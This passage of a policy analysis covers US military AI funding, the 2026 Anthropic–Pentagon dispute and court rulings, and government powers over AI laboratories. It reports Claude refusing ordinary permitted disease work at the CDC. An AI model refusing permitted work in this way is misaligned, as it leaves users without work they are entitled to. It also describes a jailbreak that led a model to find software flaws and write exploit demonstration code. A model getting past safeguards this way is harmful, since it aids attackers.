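The estimate from Moretti and his co-authors is an average over industries, such as aerospace, in which public money was often a substantial part of research. It cannot simply be applied to frontier AI, where the public share is small. A 10% increase in the Pentagon's $2.2 billion request for AI research would be $220 million. If private spending on AI research is very roughly $100 billion and rose by 5% in response, companies would add $5 billion, or about $23 for every extra public dollar, which is implausible.

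Another difference is that frontier laboratories compete for chips and electricity that are already scarce. More research money is most likely to produce more research when companies can hire people and buy equipment without driving up prices. A large government order for supercomputers might raise the laboratories' costs and crowd out some private work, at least until manufacturers and power companies can meet the added demand.

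The Air Force study's findings apply better to young firms that make drones or military software than to a laboratory that spends nearly $10 billion on compute in a quarter. The young firms resemble those in the competitions, and an award can show investors that the military is a serious customer. Such a laboratory does not need an award to attract investors. The study is also most informative about firms near the cut-off, which may respond differently from a company that would win any competition easily.

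The Pentagon is nonetheless relying on crowding in. It requested $20.2 billion for its Office of Strategic Capital, which lends to companies to attract private investors to the same projects. Nearly all of that money was in the special bill. The Senate Appropriations Committee objects that one-off funding weakens the "stable signals" that encourage companies to invest in research and factories. The argument is reasonable, but the committee presents it as a judgement about budgeting and cites no study.

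### General models

For general models, the evidence best fits the view that state funding has shifted. The Pentagon gets these models from companies, and its spending request includes 21 times as much for computing infrastructure as for AI research. One would expect that ratio if it plans to run models built by others.

Displacement is harder to establish because it requires showing that the state abandoned a public model or would have built one without private investment. Federal agencies long paid for AI research that companies had given up on, so it is quite possible that Washington would have funded a large language model if no company had. That model might have been much smaller and arrived years later. Budgets cannot settle what the government would have done.

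The cuts to military science are weaker evidence of displacement than they first appear, because they are partly a result of timing. The Pentagon requested $25.7 billion for science and technology in fiscal 2027, 8% less than the year before. But the 2026 figure included $6.2 billion of one-off money, which the Department of War says let it start some work early. Without that money, the 2026 total would have been $21.6 billion, less than the 2027 request.

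Basic research has shrunk more steadily, from $2.7 billion in 2025 to $2.4 billion in 2026 and $2.1 billion in the 2027 request. The department says it moved $1.5 billion out of research that was underperforming or not specific to defence. General AI research could count as not specific to defence, and officials might well be comfortable leaving it to companies. But these figures cover every field of science, and the department's explanation does not mention private AI investment.

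Under the computing request, by contrast, the state would own some of the computing capacity it now rents. DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal* describes a plan for hardened data centres at several sites, cleared for highly secret work and equipped with government-owned chips. A cloud company could not switch these machines off, but the government would still depend on the laboratories, which would own the weights of their models and decide whether to supply new versions.

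The plan also mentions a "strategic training core", which suggests that the Pentagon wants to train or refine some models itself. The full $46 billion, spread over several years, is a little less than OpenAI planned to spend on compute in 2026 alone. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together put that much into capital expenditure in about three weeks.

### Integration

The government still pays to fit commercial models into military systems. Private investors have no reason to pay for secure networks that only the Pentagon can use or for connecting a model to secret intelligence. The $6.8 billion request for building AI into military work covers both commercial models and the Pentagon's own, and most of the Maven money is for the same purpose.

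Private investment has plausibly attracted state funding here by creating new expenses for the state. The Pentagon could not have budgeted for putting frontier models on classified networks before those models existed, and each new model brings work on hosting, security checks and training. It is unclear how much of this spending is additional, since headquarters that buy more AI software from a fixed operations budget have to buy less of something else.

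Commercial products may still have displaced some in-house software. If an office drops its own document-search tool because a chatbot does the job, the state saves what it would have spent on the tool. Such savings would be scattered across thousands of offices, and the budget doesn't list them.

### Weapons

The state is still the main funder of weapons. For fiscal 2027 the Pentagon requested $343.7 billion for research, development and testing and $413.1 billion for procurement, according to the Congressional Research Service. Both sums include the special-bill money, but even if none of it arrives, the regular request is well above what Congress approved for 2026. The new defence technology companies receive less than 1% of the Pentagon's contract dollars, according to a Reagan Foundation figure that Lackey cites.

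Private money has replaced state money in a narrower sense, by funding development. The Pentagon traditionally paid a contractor to develop a weapon and then paid again to buy it. A company with venture capital can develop a drone at its investors' expense and offer the military a working product. The state avoids the early cost and some of the risk of failure, since the investors bear the loss if it does not buy the drone. If it does buy, it repays much of the research through the price, so the displacement may last only a few years.

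The leap in DAWG's request could be a case of attraction. Hurst said its staff work alongside companies, test their systems and give them "live feedback", and officials are unlikely to request billions for drones that nobody can make. But the Pentagon attributes the drone programme to lessons from recent wars. Drones had changed the fighting in Ukraine, and demand would probably have risen even without investors' interest in weapons.

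The delay in Congress suggests that private companies depend on government orders. Without the special bill, most of DAWG's planned purchases have no funding, and companies that built factories expecting those orders would have to find other government buyers or ask their investors for more money.

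## Bargaining between companies and the military over permitted uses

Frontier laboratories earn nearly all their money from civilian customers, so they can afford to limit what the military does with their models. Anthropic insisted on two such limits in its dealings with the Pentagon. The Pentagon could have stopped at changing suppliers, but it also tried to penalize Anthropic for refusing to drop the limits. The two sides spent most of 2026 in court.

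### What gives each side leverage

Who prevails in these negotiations depends mostly on how much the company needs the revenue, how easily the military can switch suppliers, how many rivals will accept the military's terms, and what penalties the military can impose.

Anthropic hardly needed the revenue from its 2025 agreement with the Pentagon. The agreement had a ceiling of $200 million over two years, so Anthropic would have received an average of $100 million a year if the Pentagon had spent the full amount. That is about 0.3% of the $30 billion in annualised revenue that the company had reached by spring 2026, and 1.1% of the $9 billion it had at the end of 2025.

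The penalty for refusing a buyer's terms can matter far more than the contract. If refusing loses a company *V*, and the buyer also threatens a penalty that would cost it *L* and that courts will uphold with probability *p*, the expected cost of refusing is *V* + *pL*. Anthropic presented evidence that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. If the penalty would cost $2 billion and had an even chance of being upheld, the expected loss from it would be $1 billion, ten times the most the contract could bring in during an average year.

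Claude was the only frontier model on the Pentagon's classified networks, so the Pentagon could not switch quickly, which weakened its bargaining position. Vincent reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, now calls that reliance a mistake "independent of whether we had a dispute with Anthropic". The Pentagon still had leverage because other laboratories wanted the work.

### Google in 2018 and Starlink in Ukraine

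Google had even less need for Project Maven's money in 2018. Leaked emails reportedly showed managers hoping that the work would grow to $250 million a year, less than 0.2% of Google's parent company's revenue. The pressure on Google came from its staff. About 4,000 signed a letter asking the company to stay out of "the business of war", and around a dozen resigned. In June, Google said it would not renew the contract when it expired the following year.

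Google's managers had to weigh a small contract against the loss of engineers whom competitors were eager to hire. The Pentagon imposed no comparable penalty and later gave Google other work. The project continued despite the protest because Palantir took it over.

Ukraine was in a much weaker position as a buyer. After Russia's invasion in 2022, its army came to rely on Starlink, the satellite internet service of Elon Musk's company SpaceX, and had no comparable substitute. Walter Isaacson wrote in his 2023 biography of Musk that Musk had told engineers to switch off coverage near Crimea as Ukrainian sea drones approached the Russian fleet. Musk replied that Starlink had not been active there and that he had refused an emergency request to turn it on. Isaacson then corrected his account.

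In 2025 Reuters reported a separate incident in autumn 2022, in which Musk ordered a cut in coverage during a Ukrainian advance, affecting parts of the Kherson region. SpaceX called the report inaccurate. Refusing to extend a service is different from cutting off soldiers who already rely on it, so it matters whether the report is accurate. But even in Musk's version of the Crimea incident, one executive decided whether an army at war could use its communications in a given area. In 2023 the Pentagon signed its own contract for Starlink in Ukraine, which made the US government a paying customer with its own terms.

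### The two uses Anthropic refused

The fullest public account of the Anthropic dispute is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). Most of the facts in it are undisputed.

From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of Anthropic models for national security work. The terms of use were looser than the commercial ones and allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. They prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks people without a human decision. The Pentagon did not then treat these limits as a security risk, and while they were in force it gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

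The limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see what military users asked Claude to do and had no technical way to enforce its terms. By contrast, a developer can train a model to refuse certain requests itself. Claude refused requests in this way in 2025 at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version for work on disease. Anthropic helped fix the problem. The government later cited the episode repeatedly in court, though Lin found no sign that the agency suspected malice or even negligence.

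In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on the Pentagon's chatbot site, GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". (Officials also say "any lawful use" and "all lawful purposes".) Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

Anthropic had different reasons for the two limits. It thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the harm a mistake could do, though that objection could disappear as models improve. On surveillance, it argued that AI "fundamentally changes what is possible" and that existing law had not anticipated the change, a problem better models would make worse. Dario Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it could not accept the limits.

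On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include "any lawful use" language. This left Michael, who was negotiating with Amodei by email, little to concede. The Pentagon was also worried because, by Michael's account, Anthropic's leaders had said in December that the military would need to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. Anthropic had suggested the call as a way to relax the limit, but a commander could reasonably object to waiting for a supplier's answer in the middle of an operation.

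Michael's other complaint concerned the January raid that captured Nicolás Maduro. An Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about Claude's part in an operation that press reports identified as the raid. Michael wrote that the question made him doubt whether Anthropic would let its software keep working. *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that Anthropic suggested this was a misunderstanding. Before the designation, Amodei told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use of Claude, and Michael named no step that Anthropic had taken to stop it.

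### The ultimatum

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said other suppliers had never raised them and would never have a veto over his department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk and stop it from working with the Pentagon, its partners or any other agency. He might instead use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry for national defence, to make Anthropic supply Claude without limits.

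The two threats contradicted each other, since the first implied that Anthropic was too dangerous to use and the second that it was too important to give up. Lin later took this as evidence that the government did not really fear sabotage. The threats were more consistent as bargaining tactics, because both gave Anthropic more to lose by refusing. The second also showed how much the Pentagon still needed Claude.

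Amodei refused on 26 February. He accepted that the Pentagon, rather than private companies, makes military decisions, but wrote that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted.

The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and others up to six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later Hegseth announced the designation. He accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military" and barred every contractor, supplier or partner of the military from "any commercial activity with Anthropic".

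Taken literally, this last order threatened Anthropic far more than the loss of its contract did. Anthropic rents most of its compute from Amazon and Google, which both work for the military. If they had obeyed the order in full, Anthropic could have lost most of the machines that train and run Claude.

OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified networks within hours, but the Pentagon kept negotiating with Anthropic. Hegseth signed a formal determination on 3 March. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei about new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here". Anthropic received the letter designating it a supply-chain risk that same day. Later that week the Pentagon told its offices to remove Claude within 180 days.

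### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two different laws. The company challenged both on 9 March, but it had to do so in separate courts.

| | San Francisco | Washington |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Court | Federal district court, Judge Lin | D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, with three judges |
| Law | Section 3252, a 2010 provision on military procurement | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
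| Risk the law covers | An "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system | "Any person" may manipulate a product so as to deny its function |
| Other orders at issue | Trump's ban for all agencies and Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings | None |
| First ruling | 26 March, for Anthropic | 8 April, for the Pentagon |
| Main ruling | 27 August, for Anthropic on most claims | 25 September, for the Pentagon, by two votes to one |

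In March, Lin issued a preliminary injunction that stopped the government from enforcing the bans while the case went on. She thought the measures looked "designed to punish" Anthropic, according to *DOJ to Appeal Court Order Halting Trump's Ban on Anthropic AI* (Tillman, 2026). The government's appeal reached the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, on 2 April, as Anthropic (2026) notes in its brief for the Washington case.

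The D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation in its *Order* (2026). The judges weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the harm of making the military keep an unwanted supplier during a war. They did not decide whether the designation was legal, but they agreed that Anthropic had raised substantial challenges and put the case on a fast schedule.

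The judges also noted evidence that refusing had been good for business. Amodei had told his staff that the public saw them "as the heroes" and that Claude was second in the App Store. Anthropic's annualised revenue more than tripled in the quarter that included the ultimatum, though most of that growth probably had other causes. But the dispute cost the company an investment of hundreds of millions of dollars from 1789 Capital, a firm associated with Donald Trump Jr.

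The April order let the Pentagon keep removing Claude while the judges considered the case, and the removal was almost finished by the time they ruled. A final win for Anthropic would not by itself bring the Pentagon back as a customer.

In August, Lin ruled that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, denied it a fair hearing and gone beyond what Section 3252 allows. Gellis and Masnick (2026) report in *supply chain risk* that she set aside that designation and made the injunction permanent. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that the company was pleased and still wanted to work "productively with the government" (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026).

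Lin accepted that the Pentagon could choose any AI supplier but rejected the punishment that came with the choice. The government's whole justification was a four-page memo by Michael, dated after Trump and Hegseth had announced their bans. In court, the government backed away from the memo's main claim, that Anthropic might have a hidden way into models it had delivered. It conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model and argued instead that it could not trust the company.

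The Washington judges reached the opposite result a month later under the broader law. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude as a security risk. He had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of Section 3252 but said it did not govern the 2018 Act.

### Why the judges disagreed

The wording of the two laws explains part of the difference, but the judges also saw Anthropic's power over its models differently. According to the evidence before Lin, Anthropic cannot alter or shut down a model after delivering it. The company can only train a replacement, and the Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test each new model before anyone uses it. Lawfare reports that the government also feared that Anthropic had built in undisclosed guardrails. Lin pointed out that the government never explained why its own tests would miss them.

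Katsas replied that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour every time it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon cannot use systems "trapped in amber". He is right that a supplier's influence comes mostly through the next version. But OpenAI, Google and xAI have the same influence, so the technology alone cannot explain why only Anthropic was treated as a supply-chain risk.

The majority also held that a company's motives are irrelevant, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the law covered only deliberate subversion, because it lists manipulation alongside sabotage and malicious changes to a product. She did not think Congress had meant to include a contractor that openly enforces limits the government dislikes. She warned that the next supplier would have to "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk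 being designated a national security threat".

On free speech, the majority held that Hegseth had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI regulation. The ultimatum supports this, since Hegseth had named the term and the penalty three days in advance. But Michael's memo also cites Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as a reason the risk had grown, which supports Lin's view. The refusal explains why the Pentagon stopped buying from Anthropic, but not why the Pentagon's other suppliers, such as an office furniture company, should have to stop using Claude.

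### After the rulings

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on 13 October. Former CIA director Leon Panetta, other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians support the request, according to Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*. Morse (2026) points out in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. On 20 November he still expected the full court to take up Anthropic's case. Appeals in both cases could last years, according to Wired, as reported by Bot Mutiny.

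The 2018 Act designation keeps Claude out of Pentagon systems and out of contractors' work for the Pentagon. Contractors may still use Claude for other customers, but some may decide it isn't worth the trouble. Lawyers at Blank Rome advise contractors to consider dropping Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. Anthropic can therefore lose business because of the designation, even where the Pentagon has no power to forbid it.

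The government also kept working with the company it had called a risk. In April, Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos, a model unusually good at finding security flaws, and Amodei discussed it with senior White House officials. According to press reports cited by Lin, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun deploying it. The Pentagon could replace Claude as a general assistant within months, but it may not have had an equally good alternative for finding security flaws.

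Neither side made the other change its terms. Anthropic kept its two limits despite the Pentagon's penalty, but lost the Pentagon as a customer. The Pentagon had to replace Anthropic's model during a war, which it had done by autumn. It might have had to give up its rule if the other laboratories had insisted on the same limits.

### What the other laboratories accepted

xAI reportedly agreed to all lawful uses a few days before Anthropic's deadline, without asking for the two limits. OpenAI's terms are more complicated. OpenAI published parts of its agreement, which permits all lawful purposes and then cites particular laws and Pentagon policies on surveillance and weapons. The company says those rules apply as they stood when it signed, so that the government could not loosen the contract by relaxing them later. It also runs its models only on cloud servers, where it can keep its own filters.

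The published text forbids OpenAI's models from directing a weapon independently only where law or Pentagon policy requires human control. After criticism from the public and its own staff, OpenAI announced additional language in early March saying that the Pentagon would not intentionally use the models for domestic surveillance of Americans, including through personal data that the Pentagon bought. This is close to one of Anthropic's two limits, but the word "intentionally" could still allow a program that targets foreigners and also collects data on many Americans.

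In a memo to his staff, Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater". He wrote the memo before OpenAI announced the additional language, and OpenAI was a competitor that had just taken his company's customer.

Google's classified agreement followed in the spring. It reportedly allows the models to be used for any lawful government purpose, and says they should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. It also reportedly gives Google no right to veto lawful operations. If those reports are right, Google got wording about the same two uses but little power to enforce it.

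Biddle reported a disputed clause on "minimal refusal rates." For a soldier using an AI model, that clause could matter more than any list of permitted uses, because a contract term does not immediately stop a request the way a trained refusal does.

### What "lawful use" prevents

A clause that allows every lawful use forbids only what the law already forbids. That includes much surveillance, since the Fourth Amendment and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act generally stop the government from listening to Americans' phone calls at home without a warrant. But the law restricts purchased data much less, and government agencies have bought phone location records and similar information from commercial data brokers. Reading such records used to take many analysts, but a model could combine them into profiles of millions of people with little human labor. Anthropic was referring to this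 kind of change when it said the law had fallen behind.

The main rule on weapons is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, which dates from 2012. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and senior review of some weapons. It does not ban autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon can rewrite it without Congress's approval. A laboratory that relies on the directive is therefore relying on a policy its customer can change, unless its contract fixes the current version, as OpenAI says its contract does.

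The clause still gives a supplier some protection. If the military used a model illegally, the supplier would have grounds to end the contract, and its staff could point to the breach. But this protection depends on someone discovering the illegal use. In most cases the Pentagon's own lawyers decide whether a secret operation is lawful, and the supplier may never hear of the operation. Anthropic's stricter terms had the same weakness, because the company could not see how the Pentagon used Claude.

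### Protest in 2026

Employees again objected to their companies' military work. Hundreds of people at Google and OpenAI signed an open letter asking their employers to hold to the same limits as Anthropic. A group of them, acting in their personal capacities, also filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit. OpenAI's head of robotics, Caitlin Kalinowski, resigned over the company's agreement. On 6 March, protesters set up model killer robots in front of the US Capitol.

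The protests achieved less than Google's employees had in 2018. OpenAI changed its wording on surveillance, and both companies kept their military contracts. One probable reason is that the Pentagon had just shown what it might do to a company that refused. Military work had also become more normal in the industry. Google had dropped its public promise to stay out of weapons a year earlier, so its staff could no longer hold it to that.

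### Who should set the limits

The government's position rests on accountability, because Americans elect the president, who commands the armed forces, and did not elect Amodei. According to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026), Todd Blanche, then the acting attorney general, said military authority and operational control belong to the president and the Pentagon, "not a tech company". There is also a practical argument that a force using models from several laboratories could have to follow several sets of private rules, all written by people who do not know what the next war will require. If a company's founders can outvote every other shareholder, as Anthropic's now can, the company is accountable to even fewer people for its rules.

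Anthropic replies that it never asked to direct operations, and that declining to sell something to the military is different from commanding it. The democratic argument for the government's position is also weakened because "any lawful use" came from an appointed secretary's memo, not a vote in Congress. The argument is weakest on domestic surveillance, because a government that can watch its critics closely may weaken the elections that are supposed to hold it accountable.

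Those who defend a company's right to refuse first appeal to ordinary commercial freedom. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lawyer told the D.C. Circuit that the government can choose not to buy Claude if it doesn't meet the government's needs. Developers also know a great deal about how their models fail, which is a good reason to take Anthropic seriously when it says that Claude is not reliable enough to choose whom to kill. That knowledge matters less for surveillance, where the objection is mainly about what the law ought to allow and engineers have no special authority.

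One company's refusal seldom prevents the use it objects to, because another company can take its place. Palantir took over Google's part in Maven, and OpenAI and others replaced Anthropic. A refusal by every frontier laboratory would prevent the use, but a few executives would then be making national policy. A single refusal can still have some effect. Anthropic's drew public attention to the terms of a military software contract and may have led OpenAI to tighten its wording on surveillance.

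A third group would have Congress decide. A law could bind the Pentagon and all its suppliers at once, so a laboratory could not win a contract by accepting a use that its competitors had refused. Citizens could read the law, unlike contracts that the government has largely blacked out, and it would remain in force when the Pentagon changed models. If Congress authorised the uses that Anthropic refused, the company could still decline to sell, but it could no longer say that lawmakers had never considered the question.

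Congress has been slow to act on these questions. In 2024 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have stopped agencies from buying many kinds of personal data without a warrant, but the Senate never voted on it. Officials can also apply a law to cases Congress did not have in mind. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, argues that this happened with the 2018 Act, because the court majority's reading does not match the threats that members of Congress described when they wrote it. Clear drafting would reduce that risk, and Congress could do it in the defence policy bill it passes every year. Enforcement would be harder, because only a few members and their staff could check how the military used a model in secret.

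## What governments can compel private laboratories to do

No US law requires a company to get a licence before releasing an AI model. But in June 2026, OpenAI held back a public release at officials' request, two weeks after the government had forced Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the result a de facto licensing system. The government also has stronger powers that it has barely or never used on a laboratory.

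| Power | Legal basis | What it can reach | Use on an AI company |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Buying | Procurement law and contracts | The terms on which the government uses a model | Agreements with several laboratories since 2025 |
| Access before release | A 2026 executive order, voluntary for companies | Early testing, and release dates if the company agrees | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 followed a similar pattern |
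| Export controls | Export Control Reform Act of 2018 | Chips, weights and foreign staff; ordinary users are disputed | Anthropic, June 2026 |
| Defense Production Act | A 1950 law that Congress renews periodically | Priority for government orders, compute, company records | Compulsory reports under President Biden; a threat to Anthropic in 2026 |
| Secrecy orders and classification | Invention Secrecy Act of 1951; presidential orders | Patent applications; information the government owns or controls | None publicly known |
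| Equity stake | Usually a deal with the company | Votes, or a veto over named decisions | Intel, a chipmaker, in 2025 |
| Takeover | An act of Congress, with compensation | Weights, compute and buildings, but not staff | Never |

The table runs only roughly from weakest to strongest, because a minority shareholding, for example, gives officials much less power than an export order that takes effect the same evening.

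### Buying and early access

A government that buys a model can negotiate how it will use the model, but the purchase gives it no say over what the laboratory sells to others. On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum telling national security agencies to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Larger purchases would give the government more bargaining power, but even being designated a supply-chain risk did not make Anthropic sell Claude on the Pentagon's terms.

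Early access lets officials test a model before most people can use it. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already had testing agreements with frontier laboratories, and in May the White House drafted an executive order to extend them, with a voluntary review window of 90 days. According to *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026), the White House called off the signing ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some company executives were already on their way to Washington. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had phoned the president that morning and reportedly told him that some in the industry feared voluntary review would turn into a licensing requirement.

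On 2 June, Trump signed a milder version, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It tells agencies to design a framework under which developers can give the government a model up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners". These partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure, would get the model before the public does, so public release could come more than 30 days after the government receives it. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models the framework covers, using a classified test of their hacking ability.

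Participation is voluntary, and the order sets no penalty for companies that decline. Under one clause, nothing in that part of the order authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. The Congressional Research Service notes that the scheme could miss important models if a big developer stayed out or if officials defined the category too narrowly.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

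Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 a week later, on 9 June, using the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of trusted partners for defending computer networks.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use either model, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* reports that Lutnick also threatened criminal charges. The stated reason was a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain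 the models, according to a Reuters report carried by Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

The immediate cause was the jailbreak of Fable 5 that Amazon's researchers had found. The two sides disagreed about how serious it was. According to Rozenshtein, Sacks said it made a "cyber weapon" operable. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a prompt that led the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Every model Anthropic tested could produce the same demonstration, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but the claim is specific enough for others to check.

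Anthropic did not dispute that the government should be able to block a dangerous release. Days earlier, Dario Amodei had published an essay calling for such a power, with safeguards against political favouritism. The company objected to losing a product used by hundreds of millions of people over one narrow jailbreak, with no published standard for judging the jailbreak. It argued that the same test would stop every laboratory from releasing new models, since none knows how to make a model that resists every jailbreak.

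Restoring access took a little under three weeks. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. On 26 June Lutnick let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again. In a letter quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he noted that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for the two models. He withdrew the controls entirely on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available again the next day.

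By then Anthropic had promised government testers expanded early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, technical staff to work with, and a "significant compute allocation" for government research. The order of 2 June had left early access voluntary. Some of this continued nearly two years of work with the government, so the export controls don't explain all of it, though a company has a strong reason to offer more when its main product is offline.

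### Whether using a model counts as an export

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that Commerce sends such letters fairly regularly, mostly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers. Commerce had not previously used one to cut off all foreigners.

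The law treats giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. The rule applies most clearly to a model's weights, which are the technology itself. Customers of Fable 5 receive its answers but not its weights, so a control on weights alone would mainly affect foreign engineers who work with them directly.

To apply export controls to ordinary users, the government has to show that access to a running model is an export. But the Commerce Department said in opinions issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to extend export law to remote access, which would have been unnecessary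 if the law already covered it.

The government's best reply is that a rival can use distillation to extract some of the technology from a model's answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* counters by comparing distillation to reverse engineering. With effort, engineers can reconstruct something like a program's source code from its machine-readable form, yet the rules do not treat showing that form to a foreigner as an export. The comparison is good but not conclusive, because distillation may be much easier than reverse engineering.

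Rozenshtein suggests another route, treating a model's answer as technology if it contains information needed to build something already controlled, such as tools for cyberattacks. That would cover a working exploit but not a holiday itinerary. Lutnick's letter named the models and did not distinguish between kinds of answers.

On 18 June, members of Congress from both parties questioned the order's legal basis in the *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order. Commerce dropped the controls a week later, having obtained Anthropic's compliance without first winning in court. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, a senior Commerce official, then told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to.

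### GPT-5.6

OpenAI was already working with the administration on plans for GPT-5.6 when Anthropic's models went offline. Sam Altman discussed it with Lutnick on 24 June, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Two days later OpenAI launched it for a small group of partners only. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that OpenAI had expected it might have to stagger the release, but not that the government would approve each customer and limit the launch to around 20. OpenAI said only that it had told the government who the partners were, and that such a process should not become "the long-term default".

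On 8 July the administration cleared a broad launch. It had issued no order to OpenAI, which could legally have released the model on 26 June. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, also by Conner, for the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that OpenAI had seen what happened to Anthropic and that a programme is voluntary "in name only" when the government punishes those who refuse. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, reached the same conclusion.

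Just Security argues that courts would quickly stop a compulsory permit system that had no basis in law. This is probably correct, and it may be why the request matters more than a formal rule would, since a court has nothing to strike down when a company agrees to wait.

The evidence for a licensing system is still thin, consisting mainly of one order that lasted less than three weeks and one 12-day delay. The administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it, and in October Conner could not tell which models it covers or whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* proposes that officials keep the hacking tests classified but publish a compute or capability threshold, so that developers at least know whether they are under review.

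### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act at the start of the Korean War to get steel, tanks and ammunition made quickly. The president can use it to require companies to fill defence orders before others, can allocate scarce materials and facilities, and can demand information about industry.

President Biden used the power to demand information. His executive order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), required companies to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including how they protected the weights and the results of safety tests. The companies did not need permission to train or release models. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office.

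Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's threat to Anthropic in February 2026 went much further, since he wanted to make the company supply Claude without its two limits. The Act is a doubtful tool for this because Commerce Department rules let a supplier reject a priority order for something it does not sell, or from a buyer who will not accept its regular terms of sale. Anthropic could have argued that its limits were such terms. The government could have answered that it wanted a product Anthropic already sold, with one clause removed. That answer has some force because the limits in Claude Gov existed only in the contract, but it would have been much weaker if the Pentagon had wanted Anthropic to retrain the model.

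The Act fits compute better because it was written for facilities like data centres. The government could use it to order a cloud company to put defence work first. Anthropic and OpenAI rent most of their machines, so such an order could slow their training even if it were addressed only to the cloud company.

### Secrecy orders and classification

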